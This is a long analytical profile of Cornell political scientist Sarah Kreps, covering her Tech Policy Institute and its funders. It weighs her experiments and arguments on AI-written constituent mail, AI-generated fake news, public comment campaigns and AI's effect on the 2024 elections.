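# Sarah Kreps: the Cornell Tech Policy Institute and her commentary on AI policy

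## Sarah Kreps and the Tech Policy Institute

Sarah Kreps is an American political scientist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. She directs the Tech Policy Institute in the university's Brooks School of Public Policy and studies how new technologies affect national security and democratic government. Since 2019 she has run experiments with AI-written text and used the results to argue in policy journals and newspapers that such text can damage democracy. Her institute is separate from Cornell Tech, the university's campus in New York City, despite the similar names.

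Four terms recur in her work on the subject. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A language model, such as GPT-3 or the models behind ChatGPT, is a generative AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive.

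### From drones to language models

Kreps came to AI through the military. After earning degrees on environmental subjects at Harvard and Oxford, she served as an active-duty officer in the US Air Force from 1999 to 2003, where she bought advanced surveillance technology and worked as a specialist on Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. She then worked at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites. She finished a doctorate in government at Georgetown in 2007 and joined Cornell in 2008.

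Her early books are about war. *Coalitions of Convenience* (2011) examined why the United States fights alongside allies in some interventions and not in others. *Drone Warfare* (2014), written with the philosopher John Kaag, dealt partly with how drones affect public accountability. In *Taxing Wars* (2018), she argued that American governments used to raise taxes to fight wars and now mostly borrow, so voters feel less of the cost and have less reason to watch what the government does in their name. Throughout these books she worries about whether citizens can still hold a government to account when the means of war change, and she brings the same worry to her writing on AI.

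Kreps's research shifted in 2019, when she and Miles McCain tested how credible readers found text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Social Media and International Relations* (2020) argued that social media help authoritarian governments stay in power at home and influence political debate in democracies. In her commentary, she often cites her later experiment on AI-written emails to legislators.

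Kreps became a full professor at Cornell in 2019 and the John L. Wetherill Professor of Government in 2020. She also teaches law there as an adjunct. In 2020 she became a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Lawfare's *Sarah Kreps*, her contributor page at the legal and security site, lists that post alongside her Cornell titles. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Sarah Kreps*, she is also a senior fellow at that think tank and belongs to a financial technology initiative at Cornell's business school.

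### How the institute began and who runs it

Kreps became director of Cornell's Tech Policy Lab in 2020, before the Brooks School existed. The school opened in autumn 2021 with the stated aim of uniting the university's policy disciplines, according to *Expanding the Scope of Policy at Cornell* (Aggarwal, 2021) in the student newspaper. Kreps became director of the Tech Policy Institute, within the new school, in 2022. An older biography, The National Interest's *Sarah Kreps*, lists her lab title with the same professorship and Brookings post that later biographies list with the institute. The institute therefore looks like the lab's successor within a larger organization, rather than a separate venture.

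Kreps said she founded the institute because "technologies and strategies were moving faster than the policy wheels could turn." The quote comes from a Cornell article that India Education Diary republished without a date as *Cornell University's Brooks School Tech Policy Institute Explores Intersection of National Security*. She added that nobody could safely unlock the potential of AI without well-researched policy. She assumes this more than she demonstrates it in her work, and her later proposals for regulating AI depend on it.

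Kreps runs the institute with James Patton Rogers, its executive director and a historian of drone warfare. A Cornell University press release, *BTPI leads NATO policy work on drone warfare* (2024), called her "Co-Director", which suggests a looser arrangement than the current titles do. In the summer of 2026, *Sarah Kreps*, a page on the site of eCornell, the university's online teaching arm, listed her as director. eCornell credits Rogers with "overall strategic and operational leadership" of the institute. These descriptions suggest that Kreps is its head and best-known voice on AI, while Rogers handles much of the management. Rogers has advised the UN Security Council and the British Parliament, chiefly on keeping drones away from hostile states and armed groups.

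Besides the two of them, the institute has a changing group of fellows, many with other employers. Adi Rao, who has worked with Kreps on AI regulation, was a doctoral student at Cornell and an associate at the RAND Corporation. Jon McCandless, a postdoctoral researcher, was trying to commercialize his own work on semiconductors while briefing policymakers on their defense uses. Posts on Bluesky by the Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute (2025) mention a senior fellow who studies the total wars of the twentieth century, a nonresident fellow at the Royal Danish Defence College, and student junior fellows. Undergraduates and graduate students work as research assistants, and Kreps said in the India Education Diary article that more applied than the institute could take.

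The institute also holds public lectures and seminars, with speakers on digital surveillance, the history of cybersecurity, AI in scientific discovery and AI in geopolitics. Kreps teaches working professionals through eCornell, which sells certificates and three-hour live workshops on using AI. One of the courses that include her biography, *Shaping Internal AI Policies*, covers the rules organizations write for their own use of AI.

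### What it studies, and who pays

The institute has named five research hubs: artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, cryptocurrency, supercomputing and drones. AI takes up a smaller part of the institute's work than readers of Kreps's newspaper commentary might expect. Kreps and Rao wrote a framework for thinking about AI regulation with money from the Jain Family Institute, a research nonprofit in New York. They were also working with Microsoft Research on AI policy.

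Drones are Rogers's field. In August 2024 he and Dominika Kunertova of ETH Zurich brought defense specialists to Cornell to discuss how militaries will use drones on land, at sea and in the air by 2050. NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme supports the project, which is meant to advise the alliance and its partners. Rogers also edited a handbook on drone warfare, and Kreps was one of its 37 contributors.

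The main cybersecurity project is the Cyber Test Range, which looks for hidden weaknesses in critical hardware. The foundation of Craig Newmark, who started Craigslist, helps fund it.

Two of the institute's large studies concern cryptocurrency. The first, which began in July 2024, is about who uses Bitcoin and why, especially under authoritarian governments. *Cornell Initiative to Research Bitcoin's Potential in Promoting Financial Freedom* (2024), by the Bitcoin news outlet TFTC, described a plan to survey 1,000 people in each of about twelve countries. The project grew to more than 25,000 survey responses and 250 interviews across 25 countries, according to the Cornell Brooks Tech Policy Institute's *Global Bitcoin Adoption Study*. The second study is about American attitudes to financial privacy. Fedi (2026), a Bitcoin software company, announced it in January 2026, with Kreps's institute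 and the Bitcoin Policy Institute as partners. They planned national surveys, interviews with software developers, and four reports between April 2026 and the end of 2027.

The largest sum is for work on computer chips. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, Congress provided for a pilot program on the cybersecurity of the semiconductor supply chain. The Department of Defense's *Semiconductor Supply Chain and Cybersecurity Assessment*, the notice that set out the terms, reserved the award for Cornell, and Kreps became one of the project's principal investigators in 2024. The team would first map the American supply chain and analyze databases of past cyberattacks to see who attacks chip companies and how. It would then interview industry experts and regulators to fill gaps in the data, and use both sources to choose which breaches to study closely. Finally, it would run tabletop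 exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis such as a ransomware attack or the sabotage of equipment, and use the results to develop policy recommendations. In *Made in America or making America pay?*, Kreps looked for alternatives to industrial policy as a way of making chip supplies more resilient.

| Project | Funder or partner | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
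| Semiconductor assessment | US Department of Defense | Up to $3 million | Planned for November 2024 to November 2025 | Department of Defense |
| Global Bitcoin study | Human Rights Foundation and Reynolds Foundation | $1 million | July 2024 to 2026 | TFTC |
| Cyber Test Range | Craig Newmark Philanthropies | $140,000 | Announced November 2025 | Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute |
| Military drones | NATO Science for Peace and Security Programme | $65,000 | April 2024 | Cornell University |
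| Financial privacy study | Fedi and Bitcoin Policy Institute | Not stated | January 2026 to 2027 | Fedi |
| AI regulation framework | Jain Family Institute | Not stated | Undated | India Education Diary |
| AI policy | Microsoft Research | Not stated | Undated | India Education Diary |

The stated amounts total about $4.2 million. If the Defense Department paid the full $3 million, chips account for roughly 71% of that and Bitcoin for 24%. None of it is for a project mainly about AI. The two AI projects have no published cost, so AI's true share is somewhat above zero, but a framework paper by two people probably cost far less than the chip assessment. The institute's publicity also focuses mostly on other subjects. Of fourteen Bluesky posts between November 2023 and November 2025, two are mainly about AI and four feature drones. This count is a rough guide, since drones increasingly run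 on AI and a lecture costs far less than a laboratory. Still, Kreps's AI commentary seems to be largely her own work and that of a few co-authors, with most of the institute's budget going to other subjects.

### What became of the chip assessment

The assessment was planned for a year in which Cornell was in a fight with the Trump administration. In April 2025 the administration said it intended to freeze more than $1 billion in research funding for the university, according to *The Week of Nov 10, 2025* (2025), from AIP's science policy newsletter FYI. The Cornell Daily Sun's *'Research Matters'* (2025) reports that more than 120 stop-work orders followed. An engineer working on a heart pump for children lost a $6.5 million Defense Department grant. The Sun's article does not mention the chip assessment.

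Cornell settled with the Trump administration on November 7, 2025. Binkley (2025), in *Cornell University to pay 60m in deal with Trump administration*, reported for the Associated Press that the university agreed to pay $60 million and accept the administration's reading of civil rights law, and in return recovered more than $250 million in research funding. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) states that the deal reinstates all federal grants to the university. The blog post *Cornell University makes a deal, but not a compact* quotes the deal's restoration clause, which names the Defense Department.

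If the government had stopped the chip assessment, the settlement should have revived it. But the clause lists departments, not projects, and the year-long assessment was due to end that same month. It is unclear whether Kreps's team finished the work, restarted it late or let it lapse.

### How far the funding bears on her independence

None of the funding announcements gives a sponsor a say over findings. Kreps first experimented with language models in 2019, three years before the institute took its present form and five before the large grants, so no one who paid for a Bitcoin survey in 2024 could have influenced that early work.

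The Microsoft partnership deserves attention even though no dollar figure is given for it. Microsoft builds and sells generative AI, and Kreps advises on what governments should require of such companies. The partnership does not show that she has softened her advice, and academics who study AI companies often need their cooperation. A reader weighing her proposals would still want to know about it and how much money, if any, it involved.

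Federal money carries different risks. The defense notice required Cornell to disclose conflicts of interest and barred any applicant whose conflicts could not be resolved. It also limited the industry panel to firms that support chip production in the United States and supply the defense sector, so companies with a stake in the recommendations would help to inform them. The events of 2025 also showed that the federal government can halt research at Cornell over unrelated disputes. Under the settlement, the university's president must certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Cornell's president, Michael Kotlikoff, said the agreement upholds academic freedom. Kreps comments on the policies of the same government and faces the same pressure as everyone at Cornell with a federal grant.

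The cryptocurrency ties are the most awkward. Kreps is a fellow of the Bitcoin Policy Institute and also its research partner. In announcing the study, Fedi said the researchers shared the belief that privacy is "a practical requirement for economic agency, resilience, and freedom", before they had released any results. Kreps was less enthusiastic in the same release, complaining that tradeoffs get too little attention in debates about privacy. The Cornell Brooks Tech Policy Institute's website for the study promises neutral research, but it also calls the moment historic because people are adopting a monetary system voluntarily. Its quotes from interviewees in fourteen places include no criticism of Bitcoin, and one respondent in Poland is sure that it "won't lose money". Interviews with people who chose Bitcoin will naturally lean in its favor, and the full data may be more mixed. These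 are good reasons to read her cryptocurrency research with care, but they are much less relevant to her work on AI, where the funders are different and the main experiments came first.

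## How AI-written messages can mislead officials

Kreps's best-known argument about AI concerns the mail that citizens send to their government. She and Douglas Kriner, a fellow political scientist at Cornell, set it out in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Officials treat letters, emails and public comments as evidence of what citizens want. Because writing takes effort, legislators can take a large number of letters about one bill as a sign that many people feel strongly about it. But with a language model, one person can produce thousands of different letters with almost no effort. Officials may then mistake fake opinion for real opinion, or they may learn to distrust their mail, and real constituents would lose a way to be heard.

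The first step holds up, at least for Congress. In The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former New York congressman who now works at Cornell recalls that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. The step about effort is weaker, because writing to a legislator took little effort long before language models. Kreps herself told Blackwood in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023), a Cornell press release, that the move from letters to email was arguably a bigger change than the move from email templates to GPT-3.

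The final step is still mostly a prediction. The Social Science Research Council published researchers' plan to test one version of this prediction by asking Americans whether the possibility of AI-written letters changes how they feel about writing to politicians.

### The 2020 experiment

Kreps and Kriner tested whether AI-written letters would pass as ordinary mail. Undergraduates wrote one left-wing and one right-wing letter on each of six issues, which were gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on those 12 letters and generated 100 new ones for each side of each issue. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between student and AI letters.

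The team invented the senders, combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). The team also asked about 30 offices how much mail they received, and spaced the emails two days apart to avoid spam filters.

Kreps and Kriner judged the letters' credibility by their response rate, the share of emails that an office answered. Earlier researchers had used the same measure to look for discrimination by writing to legislators under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would ignore a message that looked robotic and answer one that seemed to come from a real constituent.

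Offices answered 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. On gun control and health care, the rates were virtually identical. On education, the rate for AI letters was slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it was about four percentage points lower.

Kreps and Kriner have also put the number of emails at about 35,000 and the gap on those last three issues at only 2%. The smaller gap is hard to reconcile with the overall gap of 1.9 points. If the six issues had similar numbers of emails, gaps of zero on the first three and two points on the last three would average one point, while gaps of four points on the last three would bring the average to two.

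Calling the overall result a 2% difference also understates it, because offices were 11% less likely to answer an AI letter than a student's. On the three weaker issues they were probably almost a quarter less likely to answer, assuming that student letters on those issues drew replies at the average rate. Some offices were clearly reacting to something in GPT-3's text. Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023) overstated the finding in *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* when they wrote that legislators and their staff were "unable to differentiate" the two kinds of letter.

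### What a reply shows

Kreps and Kriner concluded that legislators found the AI letters almost as credible as the students' letters. But an office can answer a letter it doubts. One AI letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Gothamist reported that a conservative legislator wrote back, agreed about the Second Amendment and asked for a meeting, but also asked whether Rebecca was the right name. That reply would count as a success for GPT-3 by the study's measure. A lack of reply is just as hard to interpret, since offices also left more than four in five student letters unanswered.

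A bigger problem with the comparison is that the students were not constituents of the legislators they wrote to, so both sets of letters were fake. An office that ignored every unfamiliar name would have ignored both sets equally, and the gap would have stayed near zero. The small gap is good evidence that GPT-3 wrote about as persuasively as politically engaged students, but much weaker evidence that offices cannot tell a real constituent from an impostor.

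The response rate is also a poor guide to influence. A polite reply takes a legislator little effort and commits them to nothing, and a handful of emails is very different from a campaign of thousands. But a reply does suggest that somebody opened the letter and may have added it to the office's tally. That may be enough for Kreps's argument, because she is worried about the volume of messages.

Two accounts of the study accidentally support Kreps by disagreeing about which letter an AI wrote. Both print the openings of the same two letters against gun control, one beginning with polite thanks and the other with anger at a news interview. Kreps and Kriner say GPT-3 wrote the polite one, while The New Republic says a student did, so one account has the labels backwards.

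### How legislators spotted fakes

After the experiment, the researchers revealed the deception, and several legislators explained what had made them suspicious. Some disregarded any email that did not identify the writer as local. Others knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name raised doubts. A legislator from a less affluent district said his constituents "write like they talk", so he assumed the formal AI letters were spam or came from outside. Kreps found this heartening, but she and Kriner warned that members of Congress, who have far more constituents, would find such local clues harder to use.

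These clues are also easy to fake. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, pointed out to Gothamist that a malicious sender could take real names from a voter database. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3, and mistakes like the single father named Rebecca are now easier to avoid. But hardly any legislator in 2020 had reason to suspect that a machine had written a letter, and most would today. AI can therefore probably write better letters to officials than the experiment suggests, but officials will probably be less trusting of them.

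Newer evidence suggests that AI text still differs from what people write, at least on technical subjects. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked language models to comment on proposed federal rules and compared the results with real comments. Only 18–30% of the AI feedback matched points people had made. The models criticized proposals in general terms and left out the citations and personal experience that people supplied. Like the legislators' advice, this suggests that a lack of specific detail gives AI text away, though the study did not test whether an official would notice.

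### The ethics of the experiment

Kreps and Kriner's study deceived thousands of public officials without their consent, and university reviewers gave its design an extra review for that reason. The New Republic reports that every legislator received an explanation afterward, while Gothamist mentions only some receiving one.

Daniel Linville, a West Virginia delegate who chaired his chamber's technology committee, told the columnist and radio host Erickson (2023), in *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*, that Kreps had not answered his questions. Erickson called the legislators victims, noting that many have little staff and hold other jobs. His column wrongly describes all the letters as AI-written, but his complaint about the legislators' lost time is fair. At the reported rates, offices wrote about 5,300 replies to people who did not exist. Each office lost only a little time, and a laboratory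 study could not have shown how real offices behave, but Kreps should still have answered Linville's questions.

### The net neutrality comments

Kreps's main example from outside the laboratory predates the AI models she worries about. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to roll back net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. It received 21.7 million comments, by the count Kreps and Kriner use. More than 8 million came from an astroturfing campaign, in which opponents of net neutrality faked grassroots support with messages that seemed to come from separate citizens. A college student who supported net neutrality used an automated script to submit another 7 million.

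The fake comments were easy to catch because so many were identical. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, or roughly 8 million comments. Cornell's press release is almost certainly wrong to attribute the fake comments to language models, since a language model could have been used to vary the texts instead of repeating the same few millions of times.

Agencies have software that groups comments with similar wording, so staff can read one from each group and see how many copies there are. If a language model worded a million versions of the same comment differently, the software would put each one in its own group. Staff would then have no duplicates to set aside, and they must by law consider and respond to all significant comments. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* adds that advocates could flood an agency with varied comments simply to slow it down.

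Software that groups comments by meaning could restore part of the check. Spangher and colleagues used language models to extract 13.6 million separate claims from federal comments and match them to the provisions they addressed. A similar tool could group a thousand rewordings of one argument, but it could not show whether a thousand people had made it.

However, Kreps's argument fits agencies less well than legislatures. Marcum and Paine, both former federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot* (2026) that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of the comments is what matters, and it can matter a lot. Spangher and colleagues linked some comments to provisions that agencies later added, and the agencies took wording directly from 26% of those comments. Ten million thin comments should therefore count for less than one substantive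 comment, provided that staff can still find it.

The number of comments on a rule still shapes how the press and politicians see it, and people can fake that number without AI. Until September 2026, anyone submitting a file to the main federal comment site could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tried this and raised one count from 310 to more than a million by the next day, as they describe in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*.

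### Suspected campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The closest case to the attack Kreps predicted occurred in Southern California. In June 2025 the region's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The consultant who hired CiviClick boasted that it had made the difference.

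It is doubtful that this was an AI campaign. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI for it. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five, three of whom knew nothing about their letters. That is alarming, but five replies are far too few to judge the whole batch. The emails also may not have decided the vote, because almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

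In two similar cases, nobody has shown that AI wrote the messages either, although the companies behind both campaigns sell AI tools. In North Carolina, county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had not sent comments submitted under their names against air quality rules. In all three cases, the known deception was the use of real people's names without their knowledge.

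Researchers who have looked for AI text in federal comments have found little. For *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank unconnected with Kreps's institute, ran 144 recent comments through detection software. The software rated 91% fully human and only two fully AI-written. But the comments came from technical proceedings that mostly attracted companies and trade groups, so a mass campaign was unlikely to turn up there. The clearest documented case is small and predates Kreps's experiment. In 2019, a Harvard undergraduate submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a Medicaid issue as a test, as Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying* (2023) recounts.

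### What officials can do

On May 19, 2023, Kreps presented her argument to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a White House panel of outside experts. Her slides, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (2023), covered Russian influence campaigns, the results of the email experiment, and ways of listening that are "more immune to AI". She ended by suggesting that language models could also filter out inauthentic messages and help connect legislators with constituents.

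In their article for Brookings, Kreps and Kriner recommend polls and town meetings as alternatives to mail. Both are sensible, but neither fully replaces mail. District polls cost money that many state legislators lack, and they reveal less than mail does about how strongly people feel. Town meetings show who cares enough to come but leave out people who cannot. Kreps and Kriner also put some hope in detection software and in watermarking, which hides marks in AI text that software can read.

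At least seven federal agencies already report using AI tools to analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reported growing concern that this could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation applies Kreps's reasoning to officials themselves, arguing that because AI has made reading and drafting easier, a written response to comments may no longer show that an official thought about them.

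The same doubt applies to replies. According to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, Kreps and Maurice Jakesch found that personalized, AI-assisted answers could raise constituents' trust. With Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), Kreps had 120 people play legislative staff and answer mail with AI suggestions. If offices adopt such tools, a reply will be even weaker evidence that anyone believed the letter, and repeating the 2020 experiment would be nearly pointless.

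Filtering out AI text would also block honest citizens who use language models. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports a substantial rise in federal court complaints with features typical of AI writing, though its measure cannot prove AI use in any single complaint. A California law signed on September 30, 2026 instead forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted the government, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI for their own comments if they do so at a roughly normal volume. Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill would obstruct participation without doing much about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

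Verifying who sent a message looks more promising than detecting whether AI wrote it. Jain and colleagues propose digital credentials that would let people prove their identity while protecting their privacy, but warn that a central government system would have its own dangers. The Southern California air agency has considered a secure comment portal. A portal that verified senders could have exposed the letters that their supposed senders disowned, whether or not CiviClick used AI.

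## How AI-made content affects voters, and what happened in 2024

Kreps also worries about what AI does to the information voters receive. Elections hold politicians to account only if voters know roughly what those politicians have done. She argues that if false stories distort that knowledge badly enough, voters will reward and punish politicians for things that never happened. She makes separate claims about propaganda, persuasion and trust, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

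The claim about propaganda is that language models help foreign operators write fluent falsehoods for particular groups of voters. Russian operatives who posed as Americans around the 2016 election made small mistakes in English that gave them away. Kreps included one of their posts in her slides for the White House's science advisers in May 2023. It complained of homeless veterans "starving dying in the streets" while liberals invited refugees in. ChatGPT would have corrected the grammar and could have written a different version for each audience.

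Kreps is more cautious about whether such posts change votes. In 2023 she and Kriner wrote that misinformation would not necessarily change readers' minds, because most people's political views are hard to shift. Her main worry is that people who cannot tell real content from fake will come to believe nothing. They might then ignore the news or follow their party, and politicians could escape blame for things they really did.

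She held a version of this view before ChatGPT existed. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, she and Miles McCain described propagandists who produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. They also noted that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization behind much of the misinformation in 2016, tried to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them. So for Kreps, a finding that propaganda changes few votes doesn't settle whether it does harm. But her claim is hard to test, because Americans' trust in the media was already low before language models could write a convincing news story.

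### The study of AI-written news

In a Foreign Affairs article that Majalla republished as *Not Your Father's Bots*, Kreps and McCain explained how a propagandist could use GPT-2. A person writes the opening of a false story, and the model adds details and invented quotes that make the event seem real. The added text need not be perfect, as long as readers absorb the opening and find the rest plausible.

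Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested this idea in three experiments. The first used a New York Times article about North Korea's protest at the American seizure of one of its cargo ships. The researchers gave GPT-2 the opening sentence or two and had it write the rest. They tried versions of the model with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

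About 500 people per version took part in the summer of 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person read either the original article or one GPT-2 story, rated its credibility on a four-point scale and said whether they would share it. They also answered questions about North Korea before and after reading, to show whether their opinions had changed. The other two experiments looked at how readers' party loyalties affected their belief in AI-written stories, and how credibility varied with model size.

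Kreps and colleagues concluded that people were "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI text from human text. Party loyalty affected how credible readers found a story, but reading the stories did little to change their views on policy.

The conclusion about telling texts apart is broader than the first experiment supports. That experiment's questionnaire, printed in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, asked only whether the story was credible, not whether a machine had written it. A reader can suspect that a machine wrote a story and still believe it. Every GPT-2 story also began with genuine New York Times text, which probably made the rest more convincing.

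The researchers also discarded the worst stories, including one that turned into a recipe for green Easter cake. This was a sensible way to imitate a propagandist who can choose the best of several drafts, but it means they tested GPT-2 with a human editor. They also edited less strictly than they suggest. They cite two factual errors as examples of what they filtered out, a congressional committee that does not exist and a claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors appear in the stories listed as test material for the smallest model. If participants read those versions, the study may have measured careless reading as much as good writing. In their Brookings article, Kreps and McCain reported that readers could spot mistakes in AI text and still think a story authentic.

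More than half of the participants had a college degree and at least half were Democrats, compared with about a third for each in the national survey the researchers used as a benchmark. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Miles Brundage, the third author. Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds.

The study is best read as an early result about one weak model. It gave good reason in 2020 to expect that AI could soon write believable fake news. Its finding about opinions is less informative, because one short article about a ship is unlikely to change anyone's foreign policy views, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

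### Chatbots that argue back

GPT-2 could only produce a text for someone to read, while newer models can hold a conversation and answer a person's particular objections. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 paper by Simon and Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reviews experiments in which people talked with language models. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, eased worries about the HPV vaccine, increased support for climate action and reduced prejudice toward undocumented immigrants. The GPT-2 study found almost no change, so these results suggest that Kreps's early work understates how persuasive current AI can be.

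It is less clear that such conversations could swing an election. The experimenters paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to spend that long debating a chatbot that supports the other side. A 2025 study in the review, by Chen and colleagues, found that AI could be as persuasive as humans, per person reached, when people had to listen, but that traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale up.

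Persuasion also seems to work better when the claims are true. In one experiment, a model that talked people out of false conspiracy theories did not reduce their belief in a real one, the CIA's MK Ultra program. This is only slightly reassuring, because Simon and Altay accept that a model can select true facts to support a dubious conclusion.

### What she said before the 2024 elections

In March 2023, Kreps and Kriner ended their Brookings article on the email experiment with a warning about elections. They wrote that hostile actors had already used digital tools against American democracy and that language models gave them "a potent new weapon". Later that year, they called the possible consequences for democracy immediate and severe, but doubted that AI was a plausible threat to human existence. In March 2024, during the American primaries, TechCrunch interviewed Kreps for *Women in AI*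 and highlighted her research on the political risks and potential of models such as GPT-4.

These warnings are hard to judge as right or wrong because they included neither a specific election that AI would decide nor a probability that it would decide one. But an "immediate" danger should show up soon, and 2024, with elections in 64 countries, was the obvious year to look for it.

### Her reassessment in February 2025

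In *Artificial Intelligence and elections*, an essay for the political magazine Diálogo Político, Kreps (2025) argues that the warnings about 2024 were overblown or at least premature. She writes that in most elections, AI-made content was largely absent, reached relatively few people and was not important enough to change the result.

Much of the essay concerns deepfakes, AI-made images, recordings or videos that show real people saying or doing things they did not. Her best figures come from India, where 12 of 258 election fact-checks by the outlet Boom Live (just under 5%) involved AI-made misinformation. In another study, AI had generated about 1% of roughly 2,000 viral WhatsApp messages. In Taiwan, China seems to have used fake audio of a presidential candidate but relied more on ordinary false stories and local proxies.

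Other examples in the essay are less reassuring. A fake recording of Keir Starmer abusing his staff got 1.4 million views in 2023, although the account that posted it had fewer than 3,000 followers. Kreps also points out that Joe Biden easily won the New Hampshire primary after robocalls using a clone of his voice told people not to vote. His win is weak evidence that the calls failed, because he could have won easily and still lost some votes to them. The essay came out three months after the November 2024 presidential election but does not discuss it.

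Kreps gives four reasons for the small effect:

- Deepfakes were still crude enough for people to spot, for instance when a speaker's lips did not match the words.
- Governments and social media platforms had prepared, with practice exercises, new laws and detection software.
- Propagandists had other methods that worked as well or better.
- Political persuasion is difficult, even with vivid images.

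If deepfakes failed because they looked fake, the warnings were only "premature" and the danger will grow as the technology improves, but if they failed because people rarely change their minds, the warnings were "overblown" and better fakes will make little difference. Kreps doesn't try to determine which reason mattered more. She ends by crediting detection, public awareness and law with reducing the threat, but presents no evidence that elections without them went worse.

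Kreps still maintains that people cannot tell AI content from human content, that AI makes deception cheaper, and that success in 2024 does not guarantee success later. She supports the first point with her email experiment, but its subjects were state legislators, not the members of Congress she mentions.

She also keeps her argument about trust, including the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest politicians gain when fakes are so common that a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. One of her first examples is from Gabon, where the president's office released a video of him in 2019 after he had a stroke. People doubted that the video was real, and those doubts contributed to unrest and an attempted coup. Kreps later calls the video a deepfake, but by her own account the doubts caused the harm, so the case would support her argument just as well if the video was genuine.

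Near the end of the essay, Kreps warns that too much attention to deepfakes could draw money away from defenses against phishing, ransomware and online trolls, and could itself teach people to distrust genuine news. This concern could clearly apply to her own earlier warnings, though she does not say so.

### The November 2024 vote

Reviews of the American presidential election support her concession. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* found that the expected surge of AI misinformation never came. False claims about mail ballots and voting machines spread widely, but mostly through ordinary posts and images taken out of context. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* describes similar tricks against Kamala Harris, including a video that used actors to accuse her of a hit-and-run and another that slowed her speech to make her sound drunk.

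Foreign operators tried to use AI, as Kreps had predicted. OpenAI disrupted several campaigns that used its tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024), but the campaigns' impact seemed modest. The episode that spread furthest was a hoax that only appeared to involve OpenAI's technology.

### Was the fear overblown?

Simon and Altay think it was, and they expect the main reasons to last. For a false story to change a vote, it has to reach someone, hold their attention and persuade them. AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, but the internet already had more of them than anyone could read. People who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it because it fits what they already think. Better quality also matters little, since a willing audience will accept a crude fake or a misleading caption.

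There is strong evidence that political persuasion is hard. A review of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. Another experiment showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. Before the 2024 vote, Joshua Tucker and Solomon Messing made a similar case in Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*. They cited a study of Twitter in 2016 in which 1% of users saw 80% of the fake news, and another that found no link between seeing Russian propaganda and changes in attitudes or votes.

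Kreps could accept nearly all of this, since she makes the same point about persuasion. Tucker and Messing supply her best reply on votes in a footnote, which is that something that affects hardly anyone can still decide a very close election. But the same is true of bad weather or a badly designed ballot, so it is a poor reason to single out AI.

Kreps and Simon and Altay disagree mainly about trust. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but too skeptical of true news. People's ability to tell them apart counts against Kreps's claim that they cannot, at least for news in general. Their excess skepticism is close to what she fears, though the analysis does not show that AI caused it. Simon and Altay add that most people still rely on a few familiar outlets, which would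 lose their audience if competitors caught them using AI to mislead.

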